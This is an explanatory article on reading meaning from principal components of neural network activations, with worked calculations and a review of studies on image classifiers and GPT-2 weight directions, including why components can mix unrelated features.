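# Reading meaning from principal directions of neural network activations

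## Activations, directions and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of data varies most. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling introduced it in papers published in 1901 and 1933. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, apply it to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They take the few directions that account for most of the variation, look at the inputs that lie far along each one, and try to say what the direction represents, which might be the orientation of an edge or the topic of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions that Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word.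 Researchers still dispute whether such readings are sound.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. A neuron is the unit that computes one number in the new list, and that number is the neuron's activation for the given input. A neuron typically multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces any negative sum with zero. Training sets the weights, and no programmer decides what a given neuron responds to.

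In a layer with three neurons, a photograph of a cat might produce activations of 2, 0 and 1, which form the activation vector (2, 0, 1). A photograph of a truck might produce (0, 3, 1). Each vector is a point in a three-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) defines activation space as all the possible combinations of neuron activations.

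Real layers are much wider. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, gives 512 dimensions as a typical size. Nobody can picture 512 dimensions, but the algebra is the same as for three neurons. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on many overlapping patches of an image and produces an activation vector for each patch, which adds up to hundreds for a single photograph. A language model produces a vector for each word or piece of a word.

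The whole vector matters, not just its largest entry. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe a network's code for an input as the pattern of which units respond and how much. They contrast this with clustering, where an input gets only the label of its group. Three units that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns, but only three if exactly one unit must be on at a time. A network that uses patterns can therefore represent many different inputs with few neurons, and a person who inspects the neurons one by one may miss what a combination of them represents.

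### Directions and scores

A direction in activation space is a vector v of length one. It amounts to a list of weights, one per neuron, whose squares add up to one. An input's score on the direction is the dot product of v with the input's activation vector h:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃

On the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the cat photograph scores 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, and the truck scores 0.8. The score is how far the point lies along that direction.

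A single neuron corresponds to a direction, since the score on (1, 0, 0) is the activation of the first neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner workings of image classifiers, treats a neuron as a "basis direction" and a direction in general as a linear combination of neurons. A basis is a set of directions that can describe every point in the space. The three neuron axes form a basis, and so do any other three mutually perpendicular directions, because the three activations can be recovered from the scores on them.

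A network's architecture sometimes gives a reason to read its activations in the neuron basis. Barez and colleagues explain that a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes a "privileged basis". In other parts of a network, the architecture gives the axes no special status. The standard example is the residual stream of a transformer, which is the running sum of vectors that the layers of a language model read from and add to.

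### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA picks its basis from the data. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) illustrates this with a ball bouncing on a spring. An experimenter who does not know which way the ball moves films it with three cameras at arbitrary angles. Each camera records two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers, although the ball moves along only one line. The six axes depend on where the cameras were placed. PCA finds the one direction in the six-dimensional space that contains nearly all of the motion. People who apply PCA to a neural network hope for a similar result, with neuron activations as the coordinates instead of camera measurements.

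The procedure for a layer of d neurons runs as follows.

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the activation vector h of each.
2. Compute the mean vector μ and subtract it from every activation vector, so that x = h − μ.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ x xᵀ, a table with d rows and d columns. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of one neuron. Each entry off the diagonal is the covariance of two neurons, which is positive when they tend to rise above their averages together.
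4. Solve Cv = λv. The vectors v that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of C, and each has its own number λ, its eigenvalue.
5. Put the eigenvectors in order of λ, largest first. These are the principal components: PC1, PC2 and so on.

The equation in step 4 comes from asking for the direction of greatest variance. The scores of the centred data along a unit vector v have variance vᵀCv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, maximise this quantity under the condition that v keeps length one, vᵀv = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the condition, the expression to maximise is vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1), and setting its derivative to zero gives Cv = λv. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ then gives vᵀCv = λ. So the eigenvalue is the variance along its own direction, and the eigenvector with the largest λ is the best direction available. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance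 among all those perpendicular to PC1, PC3 is the best of those perpendicular to both, and the scores on any two components are uncorrelated. (Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the term "principal component" for the scores. Shlens gives it to the direction, which is the handier sense for neural networks.)

A layer with two neurons and four inputs is small enough to work by hand. The mean activation vector here is (10, 8).

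| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | After subtracting the mean | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18 | 14 | (8, 6) | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | (−8, −6) | −10 | 0 |
| R | 7 | 12 | (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| S | 13 | 4 | (3, −4) | 0 | −5 |

Neuron 1 has variance (64 + 64 + 9 + 9)/4 = 36.5, neuron 2 has variance 26, and their covariance is (48 + 48 − 12 − 12)/4 = 18. The rows of C are therefore (36.5, 18) and (18, 26). The equation Cv = λv has a nonzero solution v only if (36.5 − λ)(26 − λ) − 18² = 0, which simplifies to λ² − 62.5λ + 625 = 0. The roots are 50 and 12.5. Substituting λ = 50 into Cv = λv gives PC1 = (0.8, 0.6), and λ = 12.5 gives PC2 = (−0.6, 0.8). The last two columns of the table are the dot products of the centred vectors with these directions.

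The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. PC1 explains 50/62.5, or 80 per cent, and PC2 explains the other 20 per cent. The sum of 62.5 is also the sum of the two neurons' variances, because rotating the axes redistributes the variation without changing the total. The more variable neuron, Neuron 1, accounts for only 58 per cent, so PC1 is the better one-number summary. With PC1 alone, we could describe P and Q perfectly but could not tell R from S.

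In a real layer, the first few components may or may not cover most of the variation. Jolliffe and Cadima report that many users keep enough components to reach a preset share of the variation, often 70 per cent, and they call that figure subjective. PCA guarantees that no other set of the same number of directions reconstructs the centred data with a smaller squared error, but it does not guarantee that the directions are meaningful. Shlens lists among PCA's assumptions that large variance marks important structure, and warns that this assumption is strong and sometimes wrong.

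### Two ends and a middle

If v satisfies Cv = λv, then so does −v, so the signs of a principal component's scores are arbitrary, as Jolliffe and Cadima point out. Different software can return the same component flipped. Naming a component therefore means naming a contrast between the inputs at its two ends, either of which can be called positive.

Because step 2 subtracts the mean, a score of zero means that the activation along that direction is average, not that the neurons are inactive. Input R, for example, scores zero on PC1 although its two neurons are at 7 and 12. A ReLU neuron's activation, by contrast, cannot go below zero, so only its high end needs interpreting.

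Statisticians often interpret a component directly from its weights. Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. PC1 explains 78.8 per cent of the variance, and Jolliffe and Cadima interpret it as overall size because its nine weights all have the same sign. PC2 explains 16.7 per cent and contrasts the three length measurements with the six of height and width, so they interpret it as an aspect of shape. This works because every measurement has a name, but the weights of a component in a neural network attach to unnamed neurons, so the researcher has to examine the inputs to interpret it.

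### Looking at a direction

The simplest way to interpret a direction is to collect its maximally activating images. The researcher runs a large set of images through the network, computes the score of each image or patch on the direction, sorts them by score, and looks for something the top images share. For a principal component, the bottom of the list is as important as the top. The middle can also help, since dataset images show what activates a neuron weakly as well as strongly, which *Feature Visualization* lists as one of their strengths.

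The other way, feature visualisation, is to synthesise an image that scores as high as possible. The objective is

x* = argmax over x of [ h(x) · v − R(x) ]

where x is now the image, h(x) is the activation vector that it produces at a chosen position in the layer, and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. The method is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and holds the weights of the network fixed. At each step it computes, for every pixel, how much the objective would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and it then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

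x ← x + η ∇ₓ[ h(x) · v − R(x) ]

Here η is the step size. Replacing v with −v produces an image for the other end of the direction. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the result, because it shifts every image's score by the same constant.

*Feature Visualization* reports that without constraints such as the penalty, the procedure tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the network strongly but looks like nothing in particular. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Most of the paper's own pictures took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees.

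The dot product of h and v can grow because h points more closely in the direction of v, or only because h gets longer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore uses a variant of the objective that multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, which puts more weight on the angle.

If boats fill the top-scoring photographs, the direction might respond to boats or to the water around them, and the photographs alone may not show which. An optimised image contains only what the procedure put there to raise the score, but it usually shows one extreme case and may show only part of what the direction responds to. Researchers disagree about how far either kind of picture can be trusted.

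### Features and mixed directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as an orientation, a texture or a topic. Definitions vary in strictness. Olah and colleagues consider a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to some property that a person can put into words. Barez and colleagues also require the activation to causally affect the model's behaviour.

A neuron or direction is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and monosemantic if it responds to one. The best-known example of polysemanticity is a neuron in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, though later work disputes that reading.

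A direction is mixed if two or more distinct features have sizeable scores on it. Suppose that neuron 1 in the worked example responds only to fur and neuron 2 only to vertical edges. Both neurons are then monosemantic, but PC1 is mixed. A unit of fur adds 0.8 to the PC1 score and a unit of vertical edge adds 0.6, so you can't tell from a high score which feature was present. Suppose instead that the network represents fur along (0.8, 0.6) and vertical edges along (−0.6, 0.8). Each principal component then isolates one feature, and neuron 2 responds to both. PCA returns the same components in both cases because it uses only the four activation vectors, which are identical.

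### Four views of what to read

*Feature Visualization* admitted in 2017 to having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". When a person inspects a principal component and names it, the name may describe something the network represents and uses, or only how activations happened to vary across a particular set of inputs.

Researchers disagree about how to read meaning from activations largely because they disagree about which unit to interpret. Some interpret the principal components, because a few of them can summarise most of a layer's activity without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Others hold that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), so they fit a large set of overlapping directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. Others argue that individual neurons are the natural place to start, because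 the network applies its nonlinear functions to each neuron separately. Some researchers doubt that every feature corresponds to a single direction, and look for meaning in regions of activation space or in subspaces of several dimensions.

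## The case for reading principal components

Researchers read principal components because the neurons in a layer rarely vary independently. If a network represents a dog's ear as a pattern of activity across fifty neurons, a single component can capture the whole pattern, while each neuron captures only part of it.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. It holds that an explanation should be complete, accurately reflecting what the network does, and interpretable, so that people can understand it. The equation for a layer's computation is complete, but people can learn almost nothing from reading it, while a picture of what most activates one neuron is easy to look at but covers very little of the layer. Dey and colleagues argue that, at least in the image classifier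 AlexNet, explanations of individual neurons are both less complete and less interpretable than explanations of principal components.

### Sentences, colours and chairs

In 1991, Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence. The network read one word at a time and fed its hidden activations back in with each new word. The sentences contained relative clauses nested inside one another, so a good prediction could depend on a noun several words back. Elman ran PCA on the hidden activations and plotted each sentence as a path across two components, with one point per word. He concluded that the network had developed distributed representations of grammatical relations and of the way clauses nest. He plotted some sentences on components 1 and 3, and others on components 1 and 11. Ten components carry more variance than component 11, so the variance a component carried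 was a poor guide to whether it would show the structure he was looking for.

In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015), Aubry and Russell applied PCA to image classifiers, using images they generated themselves so that they knew exactly what varied. In the simplest experiment, they showed three networks 1,331 images, each a single flat colour, and ran PCA on the activations of a late layer, fc7. In two of the networks, one of them AlexNet, the first two components arranged the images roughly in a colour wheel. In the third, the first component resembled saturation, and the wheel appeared on the second and third components. Nobody had trained the networks on flat colours, and PCA had no information about hue, so this is one of the cleaner examples of components that make sense to a person, although it takes two components together to represent hue.

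Realistic objects were harder. Aubry and Russell rendered 3D models of cars and chairs in many styles and from many angles. When they ran PCA directly on AlexNet's activations in the layer pool5, they found the result hard to interpret because it mixed the viewpoint with the style of the object. They got round this by using what they knew about the images. For each viewpoint they averaged the activation vectors over all the styles, which left a vector that depended only on viewpoint. For each style they averaged over all the viewpoints. If F is the centred activation vector of an image, this gives

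F(viewpoint, style) = F₁(viewpoint) + F₂(style) + Δ

where Δ is whatever the two averages fail to account for. The three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total. Averaged over five kinds of object, and counting changes of position and size as changes of viewpoint, viewpoint accounted for 26.4 per cent of the variance in pool5, style for 28.2 per cent and Δ for 45.0 per cent. In fc7 the shares were 15.6, 49.4 and 35.0 per cent. PCA on the viewpoint part alone then laid the rendered objects out in an orderly way by angle.

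The components became readable only after the experimenters had separated the factors, which was possible because they had rendered every style from every angle. Ordinary photographs don't allow this control. Aubry and Russell found that direct PCA on photographs was hard to interpret too, but photographs fell into a similar arrangement when projected onto the components from the rendered images.

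### Edge filters with known properties

Neuroscientists describe groups of brain cells by their tuning dimensions. A tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of a line, that accounts for much of the variation in the group's responses. Finding one in an animal can take decades of trial and error. Dey, Taylor and colleagues looked for an automatic way to find tuning dimensions in artificial networks, where activations are easy to record, in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020).

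They ran a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through InceptionV1 and recorded one activation vector from each. They took it from a random position, since always using the centre would have favoured whatever tends to be in the middle of a photograph. They then fitted new axes to the vectors with four methods:

- PCA.
- Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, and the directions need not be perpendicular.
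- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds each activation vector by adding up parts, with no negative amounts.
- Locally linear embedding (LLE), a nonlinear method that tries to preserve how each point relates to its neighbours.

To see what an axis represented, they took 32 evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest scores that occurred on it. For a principal component v, the point with score t corresponds to the activation vector a = μ + tv. For each such vector they synthesised an image I* that reproduced its direction as closely as possible everywhere in the layer:

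I* = argmax over I of (1/wh) Σ cos(a, a′ᵢⱼ)

Here a′ᵢⱼ is the activation vector that the image I produces at position (i, j) of a grid w wide and h high, and the sum is over all positions. The result is a strip of pictures from one end of the component, through the average activation, to the other end. Ordinary feature visualisation shows only the extremes, so a strip gives the reader more information for interpreting the component.

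Dey and colleagues first tried the methods on an artificial layer for which they knew the answer. It consisted of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes and resemble the filters that image networks learn in their early layers. Each filter is a grid of 7 by 7 weights given by

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²)/8) · cos(2πfx′ + ψ)

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The frequency f sets how closely the stripes are packed, the angle θ sets how they are tilted, and the phase ψ sets where the light and dark parts fall. Only these three numbers differed between filters, so a successful method should produce an axis for each.

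With either three or six components, PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. ICA recovered all three, while NMF and LLE recovered none. Dey and colleagues suspect that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular, a constraint ICA does not have.

They then kept 16 components from each of the first two layers of InceptionV1. No exact answer exists for a trained network, so they listed seven properties they expected, based on a catalogue of the neurons in those layers that Olah and several co-workers had compiled by hand.

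| Property | Gabor filters, PCA | Gabor filters, ICA | First layer, PCA | First layer, ICA | Second layer, PCA | Second layer, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | missed | found | found | found |
| Angle | missed | found | found | found | found | found |
| Phase | found | found | found | found | found | found |
| Green/purple contrast | – | – | found | found | found | found |
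| Orange/blue contrast | – | – | found | found | found | found |
| Green/red contrast | – | – | missed | found | missed | found |
| Blue/red contrast | – | – | found | found | found | found |

PCA found five of the seven properties in the first layer and six in the second, while ICA found all seven in both. This is good evidence that directions across many neurons can be readable, but weaker evidence for principal components in particular, since ICA did better in every comparison where the two differed. PCA's failures were also unpredictable. It missed angle in the artificial layer, but in the real first layer it found angle and missed frequency.

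The researchers themselves judged by eye whether a strip showed one of the properties on their list. They warn that this is subjective and that people more readily notice changes they already expect, and they published the strips for others to check. They had no numerical measure of success. Later layers would also be harder to judge, because they have more neurons, which are more varied, and it is less clear what a correct list of properties would contain.

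### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

In their 2025 study, Dey and colleagues quantified both completeness and interpretability using AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In fc1, a layer of 4,096 neurons, they found that the first 42 principal components explain 80 per cent of the variance in activations. Explaining the same share takes 2,782 neurons, starting from the most variable. In 2020 they had estimated that a person needs about two minutes to interpret one direction. At that rate, interpreting the components would take less than an hour and a half, and interpreting the neurons would take about 93 hours.

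PCA selects directions by their variance, so it was bound to do better in this comparison. The experiment measures the size of the gap. If the neurons of fc1 varied independently, the principal components would be the neurons themselves, and the two counts would be equal. A ratio of 66 to 1 means that the neurons vary together to a very large extent, which is a premise of the argument for components.

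The comparison somewhat understates how much variance a single neuron can explain, because it counts only the neuron's own variance. When neurons are correlated, the activation of one also helps predict the others. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, neuron 1 has 58 per cent of the total variance. The best linear prediction of neuron 2 from neuron 1 recovers a further 18²/36.5 ≈ 8.9 units of variance, which raises the share to (36.5 + 8.9)/62.5, or 73 per cent. PC1 still explains more, at 80 per cent, but by a smaller margin.

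The figure of 42 also depends on the layer, the threshold and the inputs. *NISP* (2017), a paper about removing unneeded neurons from networks, reports that it takes 2,234 of the 4,096 components to capture 95 per cent of the variance in AlexNet's fc7. That layer follows the fully connected layer that Dey and colleagues call fc1. Aubry and Russell needed only about 20 components to reach 95 per cent in fc7 for their flat colours. So a few dozen components may summarise most of a layer's activity on a given set of images, but the remaining variation can be spread over thousands.

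The second measure of completeness was ablation. Dey and colleagues removed components from a layer's activations in order of decreasing variance, then did the same with neurons, and tracked how many ImageNet validation images AlexNet still classified correctly. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of top neurons. The network therefore depends on the subspace spanned by the leading components, which explained variance alone could not show.

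This supports the components as a group more than individually. After k steps, the procedure has removed a k-dimensional subspace. Removing any other k directions that span the same subspace would have the same effect, even if each direction meant something different. The top components also carry the most variance by construction, so removing them disturbs the activations more than removing an equal number of neurons does.

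*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives another reason to distinguish how much variance a direction explains from what it does in the network. The paper judges a set of directions by how well the network's predictions can be recovered from the scores on them. It proves that principal components are the best choice under this measure only if several strict conditions hold, one of which is that the rest of the network preserves distances between activation vectors. Otherwise, the directions that best reconstruct a layer need not be the ones that best preserve the network's predictions. The paper also describes the components' lack of interpretability as a major bottleneck, a claim that Dey and colleagues tested with human participants.

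### Which strip is in order?

This test used a strip of pictures for each component and each neuron. For each point along a direction, the strip showed real image patches whose activation vectors lay closest to that point. These patches replaced the synthesised pictures used earlier, because images optimised for maximum activation were found to make it harder to isolate the effect of one direction. Each of 22 participants saw the strip twice, once in the correct order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. Guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer of AlexNet, and the gap was widest in conv2, fc1 and fc2.

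The test has an advantage over the 2020 study, since the participants had no list of expected properties and their answers were either right or wrong. But it measures whether people can see a progression, and a direction with several meanings can produce one. If both fur and vertical edges have large scores on a component, its strip might run from smooth surfaces without edges to furry ones with strong vertical edges. One participant could order the strip by the fur and another by the edges, and both would count as having interpreted the component. Participants didn't have to say what the progression was, so the test could not show whether two people saw the same one.

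The way of selecting patches may also have helped the components. If x is a patch's centred activation vector, its squared distance from the point with score t on a direction v is

‖x − tv‖² = ‖x‖² − 2t(x · v) + t²

The closest patch therefore combines a small ‖x‖², meaning that it is close to average overall, with a large 2t(x · v). Along a component with high variance, both t and the scores x · v can be large, so the closest patches change considerably from one end of the strip to the other. A single neuron among 4,096 usually contributes very little to the distance, so nearly the same patches can be closest at every point. The strip is then hard to order, regardless of what the neuron responds to.

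Dey and colleagues limit their conclusion to "networks like AlexNet". They published strips for two ResNets and a vision transformer, which are later designs, but ran the measurements described here on AlexNet. They recommend principal components as one example of a basis that takes account of distributed representations, but they do not consider PCA ideal because it finds straight axes, while the activations may lie along curved surfaces. They suggest sparse autoencoders, which fit a much larger set of directions, as a next step.

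### The same components in different networks

Naming a component would be of little use if it reflected only the accidents of one training run. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) compares components across 20 networks with the ResNet-18 architecture, each trained on a different random selection of 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The paper defines a network's features as the principal components of its last layer before classification, because a single feature may be spread over several neurons. Each network classified images as accurately with the first 50 components as with the full activation vector.

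Components of two networks were matched by correlating their scores on the same test images, ignoring the sign of the correlation because a component's sign is arbitrary. The leading components of different networks matched closely and in nearly the same order, more so than in a second group of networks trained on only 10,000 images each. Pairs of networks that shared more components also tended to make the same mistakes.

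Components further down the list matched less often across networks. The matching procedure sorted the 1,000 components (50 from each of 20 networks) into 680 groups. It would have produced 50 groups if all the networks had learned the same components, and 1,000 if none had matched. The exact number depends on how strong a correlation counts as a match, but most of these features clearly did not recur in all 20 networks. A component that does recur may still mix different features. The networks trained on largely the same photographs, so if furry things in those photographs tend to appear against a green background, every network could end up with a component that combines fur and green.

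In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) support reading principal components with evidence from training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, computed the principal components of the finished network, and projected the activations from every earlier stage of training onto them. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch, a single pass through the training images. Those with less variance settled gradually, some only in the last epochs. Neurons showed no such division between early and late development. The pattern held even when they added a constraint that made neurons form spatial clusters with distinct functions.

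They conclude that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for understanding what a visual network learns. The result links a direction's variance to when the direction forms during training, which answers the worry that variance is only a statistical convenience. It is weaker evidence about what a component means, because several unrelated features that the network learns in the first epoch could share a component that forms then.

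### Directions in the weights

In 2022, researchers made a related claim about language models, but they looked for directions in the weights and left the activations aside. A weight matrix M turns an incoming vector into an outgoing one. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the matrix into a sum of simple steps:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the incoming vector's score on vᵢ by the singular value sᵢ and adds that amount of uᵢ to the output. The vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, as are the uᵢ, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. PCA uses the same mathematics and can be done by applying SVD to a table of centred activation vectors.

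Principal components of activations describe how a layer's activations varied on the inputs the researcher chose, so other inputs may give other components. The singular directions of a weight matrix, by contrast, are computed from the weights alone. They are the directions the matrix amplifies most, whether or not any real text makes the activations vary along them.

The researchers worked with GPT-2, an early family of language models from OpenAI. They read each singular direction by multiplying it by the matrix that converts the model's final internal state into a score for every possible next word, then listing the words with the highest scores. Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another, a direction had words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. Random matrices produced no themes. The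 researchers labelled 960 directions of GPT-2 medium by hand and found the clearest themes in the later layers. The first direction of a matrix usually gave only very common words. They then used a larger model, GPT-3, to label the first 30 directions of the matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and it found a theme in roughly 70 to 80 per cent. However, GPT-3 also tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, which the researchers could only partly correct.

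Editing GPT-2's weights to remove the fire direction made the model give a much lower probability to the word "fire" in a sentence that called for it. Removing other directions had less effect. This result shows more than a list of words can, because it links a direction's name to a specific change in the output. However, removing one direction from one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

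Readers of the work raised two objections that also apply to principal components. The first is that SVD can return at most 768 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. If the model uses 10,000 overlapping directions, SVD must miss most of them, and the ones it returns may be blends. The researchers replied that singular vectors might still pick up an average of closely related directions, but they accepted that the network might actually compute along combinations of several singular vectors.

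The second objection is that the directions can be unstable. If the first two singular values both equal s, rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane by any angle, and v₁ and v₂ by the same angle, leaves the sum s(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ) unchanged. The decomposition therefore determines the plane but not the two directions in it. If the singular values are only nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix can rotate the directions a long way. Many were close together in the attention head whose singular values the researchers plotted. Similarly, when two principal components have nearly equal eigenvalues, and so explain almost the same share of the variance, a slightly different sample of images can replace both with mixtures of the two.

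## Why a direction of greatest variance can mix unrelated features

Near-equal eigenvalues are one of several causes of mixed components. A few small calculations show the other causes. Each starts from known directions for two features, an edge and a texture such as fur, and finds the directions of the principal components.

### What PCA has to work with

Suppose that a layer represents each feature by a fixed direction, and that the activation vector for an image is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in that image:

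h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ and f₂ are the unit vectors for texture and edge, and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. A close-up of a sheepdog might have a large a₁, and a picket fence a large a₂. If the strengths vary independently from one image to the next, the covariance matrix is

C = var(a₁) f₁f₁ᵀ + var(a₂) f₂f₂ᵀ + …

If the strengths are correlated, C has a further term for each pair of features, cov(a₁, a₂)(f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ).

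PCA recovers the features if their directions are perpendicular, their strengths are uncorrelated and their variances all differ. Perpendicular directions have f₂ᵀf₁ = 0, so multiplying C by f₁ leaves only

C f₁ = var(a₁) f₁

The texture direction is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the edge direction, by the same argument. Because their variances differ, no other direction with nonzero variance is an eigenvector, so the principal components are the feature directions, in order of variance.

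In practice nobody knows the features beforehand, and C does not show whether these conditions hold. PCA uses only the mean and C, which can be the same for very different data. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three sets of points in a plane that have the same principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. The oval cloud is Gaussian, so its mean and covariance matrix describe it completely. PCA therefore captures all the structure in that cloud, but it misses the shape of the dinosaur outline.

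### Features that occur together

Let texture lie along (1, 0) and edge along (0, 1), each with variance 1. If furry images tend to have slightly stronger edges, the covariance might be 0.1, which gives C the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1.1, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 0.9.

Both components lie at exactly 45 degrees to the fur and edge features. One end of PC1 has smooth patches without edges, and the other has furry patches with strong edges. PC2 runs from edges without fur to fur without edges. A person could name either contrast, but the layer in this example represents fur and edges separately.

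A much weaker correlation would have the same effect. With a covariance of 0.001, the eigenvalues are 1.001 and 0.999, and the components still lie at 45 degrees. The angle θ between PC1 and the texture direction satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 cov(a₁, a₂) / (var(a₁) − var(a₂))

so the tilt depends on how large the covariance is compared with the gap between the variances.

| Variance of texture | Variance of edge | Covariance | Angle between PC1 and texture |
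|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 45° |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 45° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 22.5° |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0° |

At 22.5 degrees, PC1 is (0.92, 0.38). A unit of texture adds 0.92 to the score and a unit of edge adds 0.38, so the score depends mostly on texture but also on edges. At 5.7 degrees, PC1 is close enough to pure texture for most purposes.

The covariance depends on the images as much as on the network. If a researcher switches to photographs in which fur and edges have a covariance of −0.1, their difference becomes PC1 and their sum becomes PC2. The components change order even though the network's weights have not changed.

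### Features with overlapping directions

Two features can also mix when they vary independently, if their directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, so that their dot product is 0.5, and that each strength has variance 1. Then

C(f₁ + f₂) = 1.5 (f₁ + f₂)

C(f₁ − f₂) = 0.5 (f₁ − f₂)

PC1 lies halfway between the two features, with a cosine of 0.87 with each, and explains 75 per cent of the variance. PC2 has a cosine of +0.5 with texture and −0.5 with edge. Roughly, the score on PC1 measures how much of either feature is present, and the score on PC2 measures which is stronger.

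Correlated features with perpendicular directions can give the same covariance matrix C as independent features with overlapping directions. If texture lies along (1, 0) and edge along (0, 1), with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the rows of C are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If texture lies along (0.97, 0.26) and edge along (0.26, 0.97), which are 60 degrees apart, and the two vary independently with variances of 1, the rows of C are again (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). You therefore can't tell from the components and their explained variance whether the network represents texture and edges along overlapping directions or the photographs happened to contain them together.

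A large difference in variance helps less here than with correlated features. If we raise the variance of texture to 4 and keep the angle at 60 degrees, PC1 explains 86 per cent of the variance and lies only 7 degrees from the texture direction. A unit of edge still adds 0.60 to the PC1 score, because the edge direction points partly along the texture direction. PC2 has to be perpendicular to PC1, so it lies 37 degrees from the edge direction.

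Measuring texture alone requires taking the dot product with a direction perpendicular to edge, and that direction is 30 degrees from f₁. So when features overlap, the best direction for reading a feature's strength differs from the direction that the feature adds to the activations. For this reason, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of language models, uses two sets of directions, a "reading map" and a "writing map", while PCA uses one set for both purposes.

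PCA requires its components to be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues consider this a poor fit for neural networks, where features often correlate or partly overlap. Dey and colleagues suspected that this requirement was why PCA missed the angle of their Gabor filters. It may also help explain why direct PCA mixed style and viewpoint in Aubry and Russell's experiment with rendered objects, although the two were uncorrelated. Another possible cause of the mixing is that style and viewpoint accounted for similar shares of the variance.

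### Features with equal variance

If texture and edge are perpendicular and uncorrelated and both have variance 1, the variance along a direction at angle θ to texture is

cos²θ + sin²θ = 1

whatever θ is. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, and any perpendicular pair is as good as any other. Software will still return one pair, but rounding errors or accidents of the sample decide which.

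Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Suppose the true variances are 1.02 and 1.00 and the true covariance is zero. With unlimited data, PC1 would be the texture direction. In a sample of n independent images, however, the measured covariance typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. For 2,500 images that is 0.02, and the formula for the tilt gives θ ≈ 32 degrees. For 250,000 images it is 0.002, and the tilt shrinks to about 6 degrees. The measured variances also fluctuate, which makes the problem somewhat worse. Patches cut from one photograph resemble each other, so 250,000 patches give a less precise estimate than 250,000 independent images would.

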